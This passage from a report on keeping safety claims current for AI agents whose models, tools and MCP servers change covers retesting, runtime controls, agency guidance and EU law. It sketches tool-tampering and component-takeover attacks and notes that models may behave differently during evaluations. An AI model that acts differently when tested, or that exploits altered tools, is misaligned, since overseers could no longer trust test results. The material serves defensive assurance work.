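| The model's name, version or pattern of answers changes | Repeat the simulated trips |
| The payment service changes a field, unit or currency | Repeat the test payments |
| Someone reports a flaw in a package | Use the inventory to find affected agents, then repair and test them |
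| The evidence reaches its expiry date | Repeat the test even if no change is visible |

The expiry date is needed because a remote supplier can change its code without setting off any of the other triggers. Srivastava's register likewise calls for reassessment on the review date or when a declared component changes, whichever comes first.

The number of trials needed depends on the failure rate the employer will tolerate. By the same arithmetic as for sandbox runs, 29 independent trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%. The same confidence requires 299 failure-free trials for a rate below 1% and 2,995 for a rate below 0.1%. Srivastava requires people to set the acceptable rate before testing so they cannot adjust it to fit the result.

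For the agent with 12 components, retesting everything at the strictest of these levels whenever a component changed would take about 41,000 trials in a 30-day month. At the invented 5% rate, at least one component would change on about 14 days, and each of those days would require 2,995 trials. If the claim depended on only three components, the total would be about 13,000.

The employer can save more by choosing the right kind of evidence. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a method that marks the parts of a case that a change has put in doubt and ranks them by safety importance and the cost of new evidence. Each part then gets a plan for a mathematical proof, a simulation or a manual review. If a payment limit is set in ordinary code, inspecting a few lines or proving them correct may establish more than thousands of test conversations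 with the agent.

### Restricting a component until someone checks it

A changed component can do harm before anyone tests it. Until then, the employer can block it, return to the old version, or keep using it with less authority. The employer can return to the old version of a local package or skill if it kept a copy. Users of a remote server usually can't do this once the server's operator has replaced the code.

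If the definition of `search_flights` changes, the gateway could let the agent keep searching by city and date but remove passport numbers from its calls and block all payments in any session that uses the tool. Staff could still compare flights while a reviewer reads the new definition.

A restriction has to block the harmful route, and reducing its use may not do that. If the employer let only a tenth of its staff use the changed tool, fewer passport numbers would leak, but every affected traveller would still be exposed. Srivastava makes the same distinction. Where severe harm is possible and the evidence is unresolved, the register's rules require a tested control outside the model that prevents the harm from reaching people, and a limit on how long the restricted use may last.

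An approval can become outdated within a single task. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a controller that checks the facts, the policy and the agent's authority before each action and stores the inputs it used. If any recorded input or policy version changes, the controller must decide again, even if the input is later changed back. The controller also processes the final check and the action in sequence with incoming events, so that no relevant change can come between them.

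This would help against an operator who alters a tool definition and restores it before the next inspection, if the controller received notice of both changes. It would not detect new code behind an unchanged definition.

### Building the case on limits

The employer needs to revisit the payment claim after fewer changes than the booking claim, because the payment claim depends on a limit that the employer controls. A new model, hotel page or skill cannot add an account to the list of approved payees if the agent has no permission to edit that list.

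But the limit also needs evidence that it works. Srivastava distinguishes four levels of assurance for a control: it exists, someone has reviewed its design, tests have measured its effect, and an independent party has verified those tests. A payment cap that appears only in the agent's instructions would not get past the first level, because the design must not depend on the model's judgement. For controls that guard against serious harm, Srivastava requires measured tests and expects independent verification.

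The argument also has to include the assumptions behind the limit. The payment cap, for instance, depended on the payment service continuing to count in cents. The employer could record this assumption as a dependency and send a one-euro test payment whenever the service changes. That takes much less work than testing the whole agent again.

Limits on what an agent can do support narrower claims than employers may want, because the agent can still do harm within them. A claim that the agent chooses suitable hotels or keeps travel plans private depends on changing components, so it needs fresh evidence or a person to check the result.

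### What governments advise

Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which appeared around the start of May 2026. They advise organizations to keep a trusted registry of third-party components, allow only approved tools and versions, and regularly verify that these are secure. They also recommend being able to return to a known good version and automatically reducing an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

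The agencies want a central policy service to check identity and permission for every request. In one of their scenarios, a company gives a scheduling component broad access when its customer-support agent starts up. An attacker later takes over the component, and the agent still relies on the old permission decisions. The attacker can then reach account functions and move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

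The agencies' most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Many companies already exceed that limit, and the Lisbon agent would too, since it handles passports and payments. The agencies also warn that models may behave differently during evaluations, so an agent that passes a retest may behave less safely at work.

In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026), the US National Security Agency warns that a trusted server can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without anyone approving the change, and that users may never learn of it. The agency recommends keeping an inventory of all MCP agents and tools with their versions, patch history and known security concerns. It also suggests regular network scans for servers that staff have installed outside the organization's process for approving changes.

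The NSA's nine recommendations do not specifically include getting new approval when a server's tools change, so an organization could follow them all and still let an altered tool definition reach its agents. The inventory would also be least reliable for remote servers, because the server's operator would supply the version number.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In January 2026 it published a *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) summarize the replies in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (NIST AI 800-5). Commenters widely agreed that agents bring new threats, that security concerns are holding back adoption, and that established security practices need adapting. They saw a role for government in offering guidance,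 sharing information and promoting standards. The report records the views of those who chose to reply and does not set requirements.

### Binding duties in the European Union

The guidance from these agencies is voluntary, although a customer can make parts of it binding by contract. The G7's minimum elements are also voluntary. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a June summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, contrasts them with parallel duties in the EU's AI Act that "will be binding once in effect".

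The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A travel-booking agent would normally not be high-risk. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to establish that the system meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" after release requires a new assessment. The Act defines such a modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

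Under this definition, the provider of a hiring agent could specify in the original assessment which components may change, within what limits and after which tests. An update within those limits would probably not count as a substantial modification. It is less clear how the definition applies when an outside supplier secretly alters a tool. Such a change is unplanned and may affect compliance, but the provider did not make it and may not know about it.

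A deployer, the Act's term for a company that uses a high-risk system, can become the system's provider by making a substantial modification. An employer that connects a hiring agent to a new source of applicant data could therefore take on a provider's much heavier duties. Deployers must also monitor their systems and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software products more broadly, will require manufacturers from December 2027 to keep a bill of materials listing at least a product's top-level dependencies and to deal with vulnerabilities during a support period. The Act also covers a manufacturer's own remote services if the product needs them to work. An independent company's remote MCP server would probably not be covered, even if an agent relied on it every day.

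### Supplier, marketplace and deployer

The supplier usually knows about a change first, and can give notice, publish a new version number and keep the old version available while customers test the new one. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of tools and components must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. This duty does not cover most components published under a free and open-source licence. Many MCP servers and skills are published this way, so their users may have no supplier that is obliged to tell them about changes.

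A marketplace can store unchanging copies, rescan them and remove any that turn out to be malicious, but the Paperclip campaign showed that it cannot repair every machine that has already installed one. The six agencies divide their advice into sections for developers, vendors and operators but include none for marketplaces, although several of the attacks on skills reached users through a marketplace.

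The agencies address their advice on third-party components mainly to developers and vendors, and suggest that operators consult it when choosing an agent. That division works for an agent with a fixed set of tools. If an operator adds its own MCP servers and skills, the agent's vendor may not know that they exist, and the operator has to do the developer's checks itself.

The deployer is also the only party that knows what the agent can access. The travel company cannot tell whether a customer's agent can read contracts as well as search for flights, so it cannot judge how much harm a changed description might do. The employer can ask the travel company for advance notice of changes, a bill of materials and a period when the old and new versions both run. But it has no such arrangement with the author of a hotel review, so it has to rely on limits that hold whatever the review contains.
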